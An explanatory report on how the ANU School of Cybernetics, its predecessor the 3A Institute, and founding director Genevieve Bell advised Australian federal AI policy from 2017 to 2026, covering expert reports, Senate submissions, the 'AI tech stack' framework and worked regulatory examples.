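# The ANU School of Cybernetics and 3A Institute in Australian AI policy

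## The two ANU bodies and the policy processes they advised

The Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra founded the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute, or 3Ai) in September 2017 with Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. In 2021, ANU built on the institute to create the School of Cybernetics, a teaching and research school. Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who had spent 18 years at the chipmaker Intel, was the first director of both. During these years, the federal government was deciding whether artificial intelligence needed new laws, and both Bell and the school advised it.

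In this setting, "ANU" can mean Bell speaking for herself, an expert panel with Bell on it, the school, or the university as an institution. A position one of them takes does not bind the others.

### The 3A Institute

The 3A Institute dates from 2 September 2017, according to the college history in ANU's *Australia's national university*. ANU announced it that week as part of a ten-year plan to expand engineering and computer science. In the announcement, reproduced in OpenGov Asia's *ANU announces 10-year plan to develop Artificial Intelligence capabilities*, Brian Schmidt, then vice-chancellor (the head of the university), said he expected the institute to drive innovation, research and policy responses. Startup Daily's *Australian National University partners with CSIRO's Data61 to tackle AI regulations* (2017) put more emphasis on policy, calling policy responses "a key aim".

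In its formal statement of the institute's aims, ANU set out to build a new applied science for managing a data-driven economy, and to produce a set of critical questions, a first group of scholars and a first wave of certified practitioners. The initial plan ran for five years, with the intellectual framework due by 2022. The stated aims do not include advising government. The policy work therefore seems to have grown out of the research and teaching, and Bell's own standing, more than out of the aims ANU set.

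Data61 contributed "talent and resources" as founding partner, and ANU's 2017 annual report called the institute a joint venture. *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute*, published by iTnews, reports that the three companies became backers in 2018. They supported scholarships for the first master's class, 16 students who arrived in February 2019. In *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*, Bell (2019) described the degree as a prototype and a research project. The institute was then two years into its five-year period, and she wrote that it was only starting to work out what professional standards in the new field should look like.

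Bell came to policy through industry. After a doctorate in anthropology at Stanford, she joined Intel in 1998 to study how people in different cultures used technology, and became a vice-president there in 2014. She returned to Australia in 2017 to lead the institute, directed the school from 2021 to 2023, and was vice-chancellor of ANU from January 2024 to September 2025. She therefore no longer headed the school when a Senate committee took evidence on AI in 2024.

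### From institute to school

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *about 3a institute* describes the institute as having "graduated" into a school in 2021. ANU's *Change Implementation Plan* (2020) describes the financial pressure behind the change. The pandemic had cut the university's income, and ANU had to close a gap of A$103 million a year from 2021. As its share of the savings, the engineering and computing college planned to abolish its four research schools and three institutes and open three new schools, for computing, engineering and cybernetics.

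The two accounts are compatible. ANU had designed its innovation institutes as start-ups "of finite lifetime", so 3Ai was always going to end or change form. It also fared well in the cuts, as all its continuing academic posts moved across and its director became "Director, Cybernetics and 3Ai Institute". The plan also added two professorial posts, one to lead work on systems and the other on design, which gave the school a wider remit than AI.

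The ANU School of Cybernetics did not formally open until 29 November 2022. The school's *Launching Cybernetics at ANU* (2022) describes the event. In *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, the journalist Brandon How reported that Bell hoped the school would encourage systems-based approaches to policy making.

The ANU School of Cybernetics continued to receive outside money. Its *What is cybernetics?* lists organisations that have contributed more than $10,000 since January 2021, including Microsoft, Meta, KPMG, the Commonwealth Bank and the Department of Defence. The list doesn't give amounts, so it is hard to tell how much any of them mattered to the school's budget. But Microsoft and Meta have a direct commercial stake in how Australia regulates AI, and anyone weighing the school's advice on that subject should know about the funding.

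### Why cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control, communication and feedback in systems that join people, machines and their surroundings. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, switches the heater on or off, then measures again, so each action depends on the result of the last. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s and thought the same analysis could apply to whole societies.

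In *Why we need a cybernetic future*, Bell (2020) gave a historical argument for reviving cybernetics. Between 1946 and 1953, a series of conferences in New York brought mathematicians and physicists together with anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers to discuss what the new computers would mean. In 1956 a smaller group met at Dartmouth College under the new label "artificial intelligence", with the narrower goal of making a machine that could simulate human thought. Bell argued that much was lost in that change, including feedback and the habit of treating technology, people and ecology as one system.

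She argued that Australia, like everyone else, has "lawyers who are trying to regulate configurations of technologies they don't understand", and engineers who put autonomous vehicles on roads without understanding the social and political context of transport. She proposed a new kind of practitioner trained across those fields.

A year later she made the case to public servants in the annual Garran Oration. Bell (2021), in *After the Pandemic*, pointed out that government is a system that also builds, regulates and sometimes shuts down other systems. Most people notice a system only when it fails, as they noticed supply chains during the pandemic. Bell wanted officials to learn to notice systems before they fail.

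The breadth of cybernetics is a problem for anyone writing rules. How cites Katherine Daniell, a professor at the school, who applies it to the overland telegraph line, the steam engine and Aboriginal fish traps. Regulators need something to measure, and Bell conceded in the same interview that cybernetics practitioners need to do better on metrics.

### The institute's questions

The institute offered a list of questions to ask about any AI system in place of metrics. The list began with the three topics in the institute's name, autonomy, agency and assurance, and later added interfaces, indicators and intent. Bell presented all six questions to a general audience in her TED talk, *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI* (2020).

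The wording varied between sources, most of all for autonomy and agency. On the ANU School of Cybernetics page, agency covers how far a system should make decisions without human intervention, whether it may change its own behaviour as it learns, and who can override it. The page puts the adequacy of existing law under assurance. Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019), writing for policymakers, instead placed decisions made without an operator under autonomy, and used agency to mean acting or exerting power on behalf of others and being subject to laws and restrictions. A summary of the talk by James (2024), in *Six ethical questions to ask when designing AI*, describes agency as a matter of control and limitations.

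Bell and colleagues also put another question before the rest, about the context in which the system operates and where its boundaries are. They called purpose, their word for intent, the most important part of the framework. These differences would matter in a statute, but they matter less in a checklist because a person who works through the whole list considers every issue at some point.

### A driverless shuttle, question by question

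Suppose a city council wants to run a small driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. An overseas company built the vehicle. It travels at low speed on public streets, and a supervisor in a control room can stop it.

A regulator would start by deciding what the system includes. The vehicle's safety depends partly on the control room, the mobile network that links the two, and the digital map of the route. A licence for the vehicle alone would not cover a network failure at an intersection.

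The school distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. On one reasonable reading, a shuttle that stops at fixed points on a closed track is automated, while one that decides for itself how to pass a parked truck is autonomous. The regulator would want to know which decisions the shuttle makes alone, on which streets and in what weather. The school also has people consider what changes when a machine takes over a human process. A bus driver also lowers the ramp for a wheelchair and notices when a passenger has collapsed, and the council would have to say who does those things once a shuttle replaces her.

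Agency, in the school's sense, raises the question of whether a passenger or a police officer can stop the shuttle, or only the supervisor. It also raises the question of whether the shuttle needs fresh approval when the company changes its driving software. Many traffic offences assume a driver, so the regulator would need to settle in advance whether the company, the council or the supervisor is responsible if the shuttle runs a red light.

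Assurance is the topic most familiar to a regulator. When Bell launched the institute, she put risk, indemnity, privacy and trust under this heading, and the school's version adds a concern with systems designed in one place and used in another. Testing a shuttle on the right-hand side of European streets shows little about how it would perform on Australian ones. The regulator would ask for local trials, a duty to report incidents, proof of insurance, and limits on what happens to the camera footage. It would also check whether current road law covers the vehicle.

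Interfaces raise questions about people outside the shuttle. Pedestrians often look at a driver's face before stepping onto a crossing, but the shuttle has no driver's face to look at. How does it signal that it has detected them, and does that signal work for someone who is blind?

Indicators concern how the council will judge success. The school warns that the choice of metrics can change a system's purpose. If the contract pays the company for punctuality, the company has a reason to make the shuttle wait less at crossings. A regulator could require figures on near misses, sudden braking and passengers left behind, and publish them next to the timetable results.

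The school lists intent last, though it calls the questions about intent "in some ways the first". These questions are why the shuttle exists, whom it serves, and what power the people who commission it have over the people who live with it. A shuttle for patients who have no bus is a different project from an identical shuttle that replaces a staffed bus to save wages.

The exercise identifies issues that a crash test would miss, such as the ramp and the contract, but it does not resolve them. For example, the six questions do not set a limit on near misses. Some of the questions also fall outside a regulator's usual role, since an elected council normally decides whether to replace a bus route. The questions are most useful for finding out what the rules need to cover, but they leave open what kind of rules to have.

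### Federal AI policy, 2019 to 2026

Governments have roughly three policy instruments for AI. Voluntary principles describe good conduct, but organisations choose whether to follow them, so nobody could fine the shuttle company for ignoring them. Binding law creates duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. Risk-based regulation, which can also be binding, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones, so a shuttle in traffic would face more duties than an app that predicts how full the shuttle will be.

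Australia started with eight voluntary principles, which the industry department released in its AI Ethics Framework in November 2019. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* sets them out in full. They cover wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability (a person's ability to challenge a decision) and accountability. The department tested them with businesses in 2021.

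Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, then made the subject a higher priority. Early in 2023 the government received an expert report on generative AI, with Bell as lead author. From 1 June to 4 August 2023 the department ran a public consultation, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", on gaps in existing law and possible ways to fill them. It received 510 submissions, 447 of them public. More than a fifth came from individuals, according to the Australian Government.

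In its interim response in January 2024, the government shifted towards binding rules. It accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI, and it agreed to consider mandatory obligations for developers and users of high-risk systems. Low-risk uses were to continue "largely unimpeded". In February the industry minister appointed a temporary expert group to work on a definition of high risk and options for mandatory rules.

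Parliament was also examining AI. In May 2023 a House of Representatives committee opened an inquiry into generative AI in education. The Senate began a broader inquiry in March 2024, when it set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which took evidence from companies, departments, universities and others, and reported that November. The school contributed to this parliamentary work as well as to the department's consultation.

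In September 2024 the Australian government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which gave organisations guidance on good practice, and a proposals paper for mandatory guardrails, which would be binding duties for those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The paper proposed ten guardrails, on matters such as testing, transparency and accountability. It also discussed how they might apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can put to many uses the developer did not choose. The government wrote that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

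It put forward three legal options, according to the Parliament of Australia. The first was to write the guardrails into existing laws sector by sector, leaving the shuttle with transport regulators. The second was a framework law that would define the guardrails once, with amendments to existing laws to put them into effect. The third was a single AI Act for the whole economy, which would cover both the shuttle and a high-risk hiring tool.

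The guardrails overlap most with the institute's questions about assurance and about the parts of agency that concern responsibility. Testing, transparency and accountability apply once somebody has decided to build the shuttle, but the questions about intent start before that decision.

After the proposal, the government published a national AI plan in December 2025. In April 2026 it tabled its formal response to the Select Committee, 17 months after the committee reported.

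## Bell's advisory roles and the 2023 report on generative AI

When the government proposed its guardrails in September 2024, Bell had been advising ministers on science and technology for about five years. She did so as one of several members of the National Science and Technology Council, where ministers and appointed experts discuss science advice to the government, and as a co-author of expert panel reports.

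### The National Science and Technology Council

The council advises the prime minister and other ministers on new scientific and technological developments, scientific questions that bear on government policy, and the science system, including research capability and education. Its entry in the federal government's directory, *National Science and Technology Council*, lists it as an advisory board with up to six paid members. The prime minister established the council without legislation and chairs it, with the science minister as deputy chair and Australia's Chief Scientist as executive officer. The council does not table an annual report, so people outside government learn about its work mainly from the short communiqués it issues after meetings.

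Government pages use two names for the same body. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced Bell's first appointment under the headline *New members appointed to National Science and Technology Advisory Council*, but the text of the announcement, the directory and the communiqués omit "Advisory".

That announcement is undated, but it refers to the 2018–19 budget and to a council the government had "announced recently", which suggests late 2018 or early 2019. Bell was directing the 3A Institute at the time. Brian Schmidt, then ANU's vice-chancellor, joined with her, so two of the six new expert members came from ANU.

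The directory lists Bell's later term as 28 February 2023 to 27 February 2026, but the National Science and Technology Council (2025) noted that its meeting on 5 November 2025 was her last, after two terms. She held the seat personally, and kept it when she left the school to become vice-chancellor and after she left that job. Her membership therefore does not mean that the council's advice came from the school or ANU.

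The seat gave Bell regular but infrequent access to senior ministers. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *NSTC communiques*, the council met three times in 2023 and three times in 2024, then not again for almost a year. The prime minister opened some of these meetings, and the industry and science minister led the others. AI was one of many subjects. At Bell's last meeting, the prime minister mentioned AI in opening remarks, but the council approved advice on research infrastructure and on countering misinformation, and its two planned projects concerned trust in science and Indigenous knowledge.

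### The 2019 report on ethical AI

The first large report on AI with Bell's name on it was *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*, published in July 2019 by the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), which convenes expert panels from the national academies. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) and the Chief Scientist commissioned the report as part of a series on emerging technologies. ACOLA issued a media release about the project in May 2018, before Bell joined the NSTC.

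A working group of seven wrote the 2019 report. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, and Neil Levy, a philosopher, co-chaired the group. The other members were Bell, Anthony Elliott, James Maclaurin, Iven Mareels and Fiona Wood, whose fields ranged from sociology to burns surgery. Walsh, Levy and colleagues (2019) list all seven as authors but don't say who wrote which part.

The group was cautious about creating new laws to regulate AI. It acknowledged the common argument that AI needs its own legal framework, but held that human rights law and existing rules on privacy and data security offered "ample scope" to govern much of what AI does. It said governments should first apply those rules to new problems and change them only where necessary. It also thought that competition policy might need updating, because a few companies were already building data monopolies, and that the law on data ownership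 and sharing might need strengthening.

For the driverless shuttle, this approach would mean amending the parts of road law that assumed a human driver. That is close to the first of the three legal options the government set out in 2024.

The group proposed an independently led AI body that would bring together government, industry and researchers, and oversee a national framework. The framework could include public education about AI, buying guidelines for government agencies and small businesses, and investment in research. The guidelines would explain how technology interacts with "social systems and legal frameworks", which was also the 3A Institute's main interest.

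The new body's proposed powers are less clear. ACOLA compared it to the Australian Communications and Media Authority, a regulator that can enforce rules. But the tasks ACOLA listed were providing leadership and oversight, promoting codes of practice and encouraging innovation, and a body could do most of that without the power to punish companies. ACOLA also wanted existing institutions to handle many AI issues. A minister could have read the report as support for either a new regulator or a well-funded coordinating office.

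The report also discussed how to measure success, a question the institute put under "indicators". The group argued that gross domestic product and measures of income inequality could hide problems, and suggested adding measures of wellbeing and digital inclusion. These suggestions are more specific than the institute's questions, but they concern the whole country and would not help a regulator judge a single system.

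### The COVIDSafe report

In 2020 Bell worked on a much shorter report about why people download and keep using COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app. The report focused on trust. The app recorded when two phones came near each other, and health officials could use that record only if someone who tested positive agreed to upload it. People had to trust the government enough to install the app, leave it running and share the data. A law requiring good security would help build that trust, but it could not make people use the app.

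### How the 2023 report came about

By early 2023, generative AI had made parts of the 2019 report look dated. Walsh and colleagues had covered AI's uses largely sector by sector, from mining to health care, but a single large language model can be used across sectors. The same model can draft a patient's discharge letter and screen job applications.

In February 2023 the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, asked the council to look into generative AI. Brookes reported in *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan* that Husic revealed the request at the National Press Club the following month, when the findings were due "shortly". The council commissioned the report, which ACOLA convened with three of the national academies. The experts delivered it in March, so they had weeks to produce it, while the 2019 project had taken more than a year.

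*Rapid Response Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) answered two questions. The first was about the opportunities and risks of large language models and multimodal foundation models over the next two, five and ten years. (A multimodal foundation model is a general-purpose model that works with several kinds of material, such as text, images and sound.) The second called for examples of what other advanced economies had done about AI since the launch of models like ChatGPT.

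The report's lead authors were Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq. ACOLA, which lists the report as *Generative AI*, also credits 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers. The report collects and summarises what specialists already knew, since the schedule left little time for new research.

Burgess and Thomas both belonged to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which spans several universities, so the report should not be treated as an ANU report. In *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, published on the centre's website, Campbell (2024) described the report as "co-led" by the two. Unusually, Bell was a lead author of the report and also sat on the council that commissioned it. The peer reviewers and the large number of contributors provided some check on this dual role.

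### What the 2023 report covered

The three time horizons end in March 2025, March 2028 and March 2033. The experts were wary of looking that far ahead. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* quotes a passage that mentions the "speed of innovation, quantum of investment and lack of technical information", all of which make a ten-year forecast difficult. Technical information was lacking partly because of commercial secrecy, and outside experts cannot say much about how a model will develop if its developer won't explain how it built the current version.

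Bell presented the findings to the council on 29 March 2023. She spoke about recent developments, business models, ethics and possible problems with the transparency of data sources (National Science and Technology Council, 2023). If a company doesn't disclose what it trained a model on, a hospital that buys access cannot easily tell whether the training material included private records or copyrighted work. Members then discussed productivity, future jobs, misinformation and regulation.

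The report also treated ownership as a risk for Australia. A few large companies, most of them in the United States, controlled the models and the computing power needed to train them. An Australian business that builds a service on one of these models depends on a foreign supplier, which can change the model, raise the price or withdraw access. Australian regulators may also find it hard to get information from a company whose engineers and records are overseas.

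The report rated Australia's capability in language models as fairly weak, although the country had strengths in related fields such as computer vision and robotics. Australia was therefore not well placed to build its own alternative. This matters for regulation because a country that imports most of its models has more influence over how people use them than over how developers make them.

The survey answering the second question soon became outdated. ChatGPT had appeared at the end of November 2022, so the experts had only about four months of government responses to examine. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. A minister could learn from the March 2023 survey which approaches other governments were considering, but it contained very little evidence on whether any of them worked.

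Parts of the report's technical picture are now out of date. Chinese developers release strong models that anyone can download and run, so the field is less American than it was in early 2023 and businesses have more choice of supplier. The concern about dependence on foreign companies still applies, because few of the strongest models come from outside the United States and China. The minister's questions were about models that generate content, but developers now also use these models to build agents that can carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software. A risk assessment for a chatbot that gives bad advice would miss much of what can go wrong when an agent acts on that advice itself.

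### Evidence or recommendations?

The 2023 report summarises evidence but doesn't recommend a course of action, and the minister didn't ask for a recommendation in either question. The 2019 report, by contrast, proposed an independent body and a national framework.

The report is evidence that Bell and three colleagues considered concentrated ownership a risk, but not that she supported or opposed an Australian AI Act. Someone could accept everything in it and still prefer to amend existing laws, as Bell and the other members of the 2019 group had suggested.

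A summary can still influence policy through what it includes. Once experts have told a minister that a few foreign companies control the technology, the minister will find it harder to treat AI as a matter for local users alone. Bell also kept using the report and later tabled it in the Senate inquiry.

### Use in the June 2023 discussion paper

The government published the report on 1 June 2023, more than two months after Bell presented it to the council. The discussion paper that opened the consultation on safe and responsible AI came out the same day. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic presented the two papers as the start of a discussion about safeguards.

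The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) wrote that the report had informed the discussion paper, and Nickels (2023), in *ADM+S acknowledged for contribution to Commonwealth Governments' discussion paper*, wrote that the discussion paper built on it. The report explained the technology and its likely effects, while the discussion paper covered the rules in Australia and overseas.

The department borrowed most clearly from the report in the questions it put to the public. Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) describes a list of 20 questions. In question 19, the department asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models and multimodal foundation models, the two categories the report had covered. This is one of the harder questions in AI regulation because a risk-based law sorts systems by use, and these models have no fixed use.

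Other parts of the discussion paper drew less on the report. One of its main arguments was that Australia is a small, open economy and should keep its rules compatible with those of its trading partners. The two questions put to the experts did not cover trade and law.

Campbell notes that the government cited the report, alongside a submission from ADM+S, in its interim response of January 2024, after the consultation had closed. The citation shows that officials were still reading the report. It does not show that the report persuaded them to consider mandatory rules, because by then they also had the public submissions.

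### The 2024 AI Expert Group

The interim response also promised an expert body to help develop the guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) names its 12 members. Neither Bell nor anyone from the School of Cybernetics is among them, and the list doesn't give an ANU post for any member.

The group first met on 2 February 2024, and the government set it up to run until 30 June. Its task was to advise on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings. This work was much closer to drafting rules than the 2023 panel's had been. Its members included specialists in consumer and intellectual property law, computer scientists, and the heads of organisations that work on responsible AI.

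Some of them had worked with Bell before. Walsh had co-chaired the 2019 report. Walsh, Nicolas Suzor, Kimberlee Weatherall and Ed Santow, a third of the group, had all contributed to the 2023 report or reviewed it, so they brought the knowledge behind it to the group, although none of them represented the school. CSIRO, whose data science arm had co-founded the 3A Institute, also had a direct link to the group through its chief scientist, Bronwyn Fox.

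Accounts differ on how much the group decided. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) says that the group "led the development" of the September proposal, while the department described the group's role as giving advice. Three ADM+S researchers, Weatherall, Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, were in the group, so ADM+S had a reason to emphasise the group's importance. Even by the department's account, the group had a formal role in designing the guardrails, which the school did not. Bell still had her seat on the National Science and Technology Council, but the school itself contributed to the debate through written submissions and evidence to parliamentary committees.

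## What the school told government and Parliament

### Generative AI in classrooms

In July 2023, while the industry department's consultation on safe and responsible AI was still open, ANU made a nine-page submission to a separate inquiry, the House of Representatives committee's study of generative AI in education. The abstract of the submission, *Response to the inquiry into the use of generative artificial intelligence*, identifies its source only as "one of the newest academic units" at ANU. This was very likely the School of Cybernetics, since the school reported an invitation to Parliament for the same inquiry.

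The school began with definitions from the two ACOLA reports that Bell had helped to write. The 2019 report defined AI as a collection of related technologies for solving problems that would otherwise need human thought, and the 2023 report defined generative AI. The school accepted both definitions but thought they left out the data, the human labour and the "processes, regulations, and rules" that AI also depends on. It concluded that the committee was asking about a collection of technologies and the systems around them rather than one new tool.

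An education department that blocks a chatbot on school networks has dealt with only one product. Students can still reach the same model through another app or at home, and the department must still decide who may store their essays and how much value take-home assignments still have. But a principal who must decide this week whether to allow the chatbot gets little help from hearing that the matter is "more nuanced and more subtle" than it looks.

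The school thought that AI could work well in a range of school and university settings. It based this on its own teaching, which it called "relevant and extensible" to generative AI. That teaching is weak evidence for how AI would work with schoolchildren. The master's program had enrolled only 87 students by 2024, all of them adults, and the school chose them partly for how they would work together as a group.

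The school had objected to treating AI as a product before this inquiry. Its *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Mary Catherine Bateson, who regretted that people had chosen "marketable gadgets" over a deeper understanding of the world. Her parents, Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, took part in the early cybernetics conferences.

*Artificial Intelligence for People*, a joint report by the ANU School of Cybernetics and the Australian French Association for Research and Innovation (AFRAN), gives a more concrete reason to look beyond the product. An AI system that labels images learns from training data that often stems from historical injustices, which amplified some voices and minimised others. The system then tends to privilege one type of person when it labels a new picture. The fault is in the data before anyone designs an app. A regulator that tested only the app might detect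 the bias, but the company selling it might be unable to fix it.

### Six ANU submissions to the Senate

The Senate Select Committee's inquiry covered a broader subject than education. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists 245 submissions to the inquiry, six of them from ANU bodies or officers. Andrew Meares, Katherine Daniell, Maia Gould and Matthew Holt lodged Submission 70, which the committee listed under their names, with the School of Cybernetics as their affiliation.

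The university lodged Submission 61 in its own name, and its deputy vice-chancellor for research and innovation, Lachlan Blackhall, lodged Submission 72. The other three came from the Responsible Innovation Lab (65), the Integrated Artificial Intelligence Network (66) and the Tech Policy Design Centre (68). Submission 70 is therefore not the university's view, and Submission 61 is the best starting point for ANU's institutional position.

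The network's contribution shows how much the emphasis could differ within one university. Charles Gretton, an AI researcher at ANU, adapted his part of it into an article, *Fostering a successful and responsible AI industry for Australia*. He argued that Australia was not demanding enough of the AI future and that its governments should "get serious or get burned". He worried about how much agency the country would give up by following others. The 3A Institute had used "agency" for a different problem, such as whether a passenger can stop a driverless shuttle. A government could act on both concerns, but Gretton's leads first to industry policy and the institute's to rules about control.

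### Bell's appearance on 20 May 2024

Bell gave evidence to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Canberra on the first of its six hearing days. *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of the committee's final report, describes her as both vice-chancellor and the school's founder and inaugural director.

The two titles make it harder to tell whose evidence this was. A vice-chancellor can speak for a university, but ANU had also sent the committee a submission in its own name. The committee recorded a written answer to a question from that day under the school's name, which suggests that senators treated at least some of the evidence as the school's. The safest reading is that Bell spoke from her own expertise, which she had developed largely at the school and the institute that preceded it.

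She also tabled two documents that the school had not written, adding both to the committee's published evidence. They were her 2021 chapter "Talking to AI: An anthropological encounter with artificial intelligence", from a handbook of cultural anthropology, and the 2023 report on generative AI.

The chapter predates ChatGPT, so it offered senators an anthropologist's view of AI but did not cover the products that had prompted much of their inquiry. The report covered those products directly, but it was 14 months old by then.

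### The AI technology stack

Bell's clearest influence on the committee's final report is its definition of the "AI tech stack", the layers of infrastructure and technology that make up an AI system. The committee took most of its definitions from the industry department's 2023 discussion paper, but for this one it cited page 34 of the transcript of her hearing. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Learning Experiences (LX) Program Guide* (2024), a catalogue of its short courses, calls the stack a tool that the school developed.

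The committee named four layers: telecommunications networks, computing and storage, "technology", and the applications and interfaces that bring a service to the consumer. It did not say what a regulator should do at each layer.

Suppose an electricity company runs a chatbot for customers who are behind on their bills. A customer's question travels from her phone over a mobile network and perhaps through an undersea cable. A communications regulator can set rules on coverage and on how operators handle outages, as it would for any other service. The energy regulator could also require the company to keep a telephone line open, so that a network fault or a confusing chatbot doesn't cut customers off from help.

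The message then reaches a data centre, where chips run the model and the operator may store the conversation. The customer may have explained that she lost her job or is ill. A privacy regulator could limit how long the company keeps that record, who can read it and whether it may leave Australia. Planning and environmental authorities also have a role at this layer, because data centres use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. The Senate had asked the committee to examine AI's environmental effects, and a regulator that examined only what the customer sees would miss them.

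"Technology" is the vaguest of the four labels. It is best read as covering the AI model and the software around it. The law could require the developer to test the model, publish its known weaknesses and disclose where the training data came from. But the developer is probably overseas and has probably never heard of this electricity company. It can measure how often its model invents facts in general, but it can't easily test whether the model answers questions about New South Wales payment plans correctly.

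The electricity company controls the application layer. It chooses the model, writes its instructions, connects it to customer accounts and decides whether the chatbot may agree to a payment plan or only describe one. A regulator could require the company to tell customers they are dealing with a machine, pass difficult cases to a person, and honour what the chatbot promises. This layer is also the easiest for an Australian regulator to reach, because the company has an office in Australia and holds a licence that could be revoked.

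The layers are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose the chatbot tells the customer she doesn't qualify for a hardship plan when she does. The model may have made up a rule. The company may have loaded last year's policy, or the link to her account may have failed, so the chatbot answered without her details. She sees the same wrong answer in each case, but a different organisation may have to fix it. An investigator who knows the stack can ask each organisation for the right records.

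The layers are easy to confuse. The committee gave "ChatGPT-4" as an example of both a general-purpose model and a product that reaches a consumer through the stack. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a model, while ChatGPT was an application that used it. The distinction matters in law because other companies built their own applications on GPT-4. A duty to test the model would fall on OpenAI, but a duty to warn customers would fall on whichever company ran the application.

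The stack is also hard to combine with risk-based regulation, because a system's use is clear at the application layer but harder to see at the layers below. The same data centre might serve both the hardship chatbot and one that suggests recipes, and its operator may not know which is which. A government that wanted to impose duties at the lower layers would need to base them on something other than use, such as the amount of computing power or the model's general abilities. The stack helps to locate this problem but doesn't provide a threshold for those duties.

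In 2023 the school told the House committee that AI depends on data, human labour and rules. The Senate committee's later definition includes none of these. It describes the equipment and software well enough, but someone relying on it alone could overlook the people who label the training data or the staff who take over when a chatbot fails.

### The question about South Korea

At the same hearing, Greens senator David Shoebridge asked about South Korea's ban on deepfakes in elections. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person, usually made with AI. Shoebridge was the committee's deputy chair, according to its *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The school took the question on notice, meaning it would reply in writing, and the committee received the answer on 13 June 2024.

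South Korea had recently banned deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. A ban like this applies to people who make or spread deepfakes, whereas a rule requiring developers to put a hidden watermark in every generated image would regulate the models themselves.

The committee's record does not show that the school endorsed a ban. The senator chose the subject, and the title of the answer names a foreign law without recommending that Australia copy it. Senators also asked the Tech Policy Design Centre that day about a New York law on independent audits of AI systems, and in August they asked the Attorney-General's Department about banning or criminalising election deepfakes. By the time the committee included prohibitions among the options it wanted the government to review, in Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024), it had heard about deepfakes from several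 sources.

### Briefings and courses

The school also taught the politicians who were examining AI. On 2 July 2024, Bell and Meares were due to present a 90-minute session on the stack at Parliament House. The House committee on employment, education and training, which had run the inquiry into generative AI in education, had requested the session, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Decoding AI for MPs and Senators and staff* (2024). The school also invited members of the Senate's Select Committee, their staff and the committee's secretariat. It scheduled a second session for 19 August and invited both committees (*Decoding AI for MPs and Senators and staff*, 2024). The invitations don't show how many senators came.

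The school said it aimed to help people ask "more insightful and effective questions" about the design, regulation and upkeep of AI systems. The 3A Institute had taken the same approach with its list of questions. Legislators could use the stack whether they favoured strict or very light rules.

The Select Committee was in the middle of its hearings, and the second session fell three days after senators had questioned Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Meares, who had signed Submission 70, and Bell, who had been a witness, were also offering to teach the committee's members how to think about the subject. Parliamentary committees often need such help, and a House committee had asked for it. But a short course normally leaves no public transcript that would let others check and dispute what was said, as they can with evidence given at a hearing.

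The school also sold training in the stack. Its catalogue offered organisations a 90-minute workshop on it, and a place on a one-day public course cost $2,310. The school therefore had financial as well as academic reasons to want officials to adopt its vocabulary.

In August 2024 the school was training more than 200 senior executives from one federal agency in AI leadership, according to *National Skills Taxonomy Discussion Paper Response* (King, Daniell and colleagues, 2024). A one-day AI course that the school ran with Microsoft in 2019 and 2020 had also included people from government. Microsoft later made its own submission to the Select Committee. Through these courses the school could reach the officials who would have to carry out any new AI rules, whether or not a committee adopted its advice.

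### Skills before rules

King and colleagues wrote their response for a consultation on a national classification of skills. Three of them, Meares, Daniell and Holt, had also signed Submission 70. The response gives the school's fullest explanation of what it thought Australia needed to manage AI, though it proposes no rules for the technology.

They mainly argued that skills can belong to a group as well as to a person. A hospital may be good at introducing new software because its nurses, technicians and lawyers work well together, even if none of them could manage the job alone. A list of individual qualifications would not show that ability. They therefore wanted any national classification to describe the skills of groups and organisations too, and they preferred governance coordinated across sectors.

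They also objected to treating a skill as useful regardless of its purpose. Picking locks is a valuable skill for a locksmith, but a burglar can use it to do harm. They noted that engineers and surgeons develop some of their skills only under strict codes of conduct. The comparison could support licensing people who build AI, but the school did not ask for that here.

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *How will we shape our AI enabled futures?* (2022) records suggestions from a discussion about careers in AI that students outside computing and engineering should study AI, and that computer science degrees should include more of the humanities. The school acknowledged that most degree structures don't support this kind of collaboration between disciplines well. Its own master's program was one attempt to work around the problem, although a program of that size could supply only a small share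 of public servants.

King and colleagues justified the school's mix of staff and students with requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed in the 1950s. In its original form, it holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. A thermostat connected only to a heater can keep a room warm in winter but cannot cool it in a heatwave.

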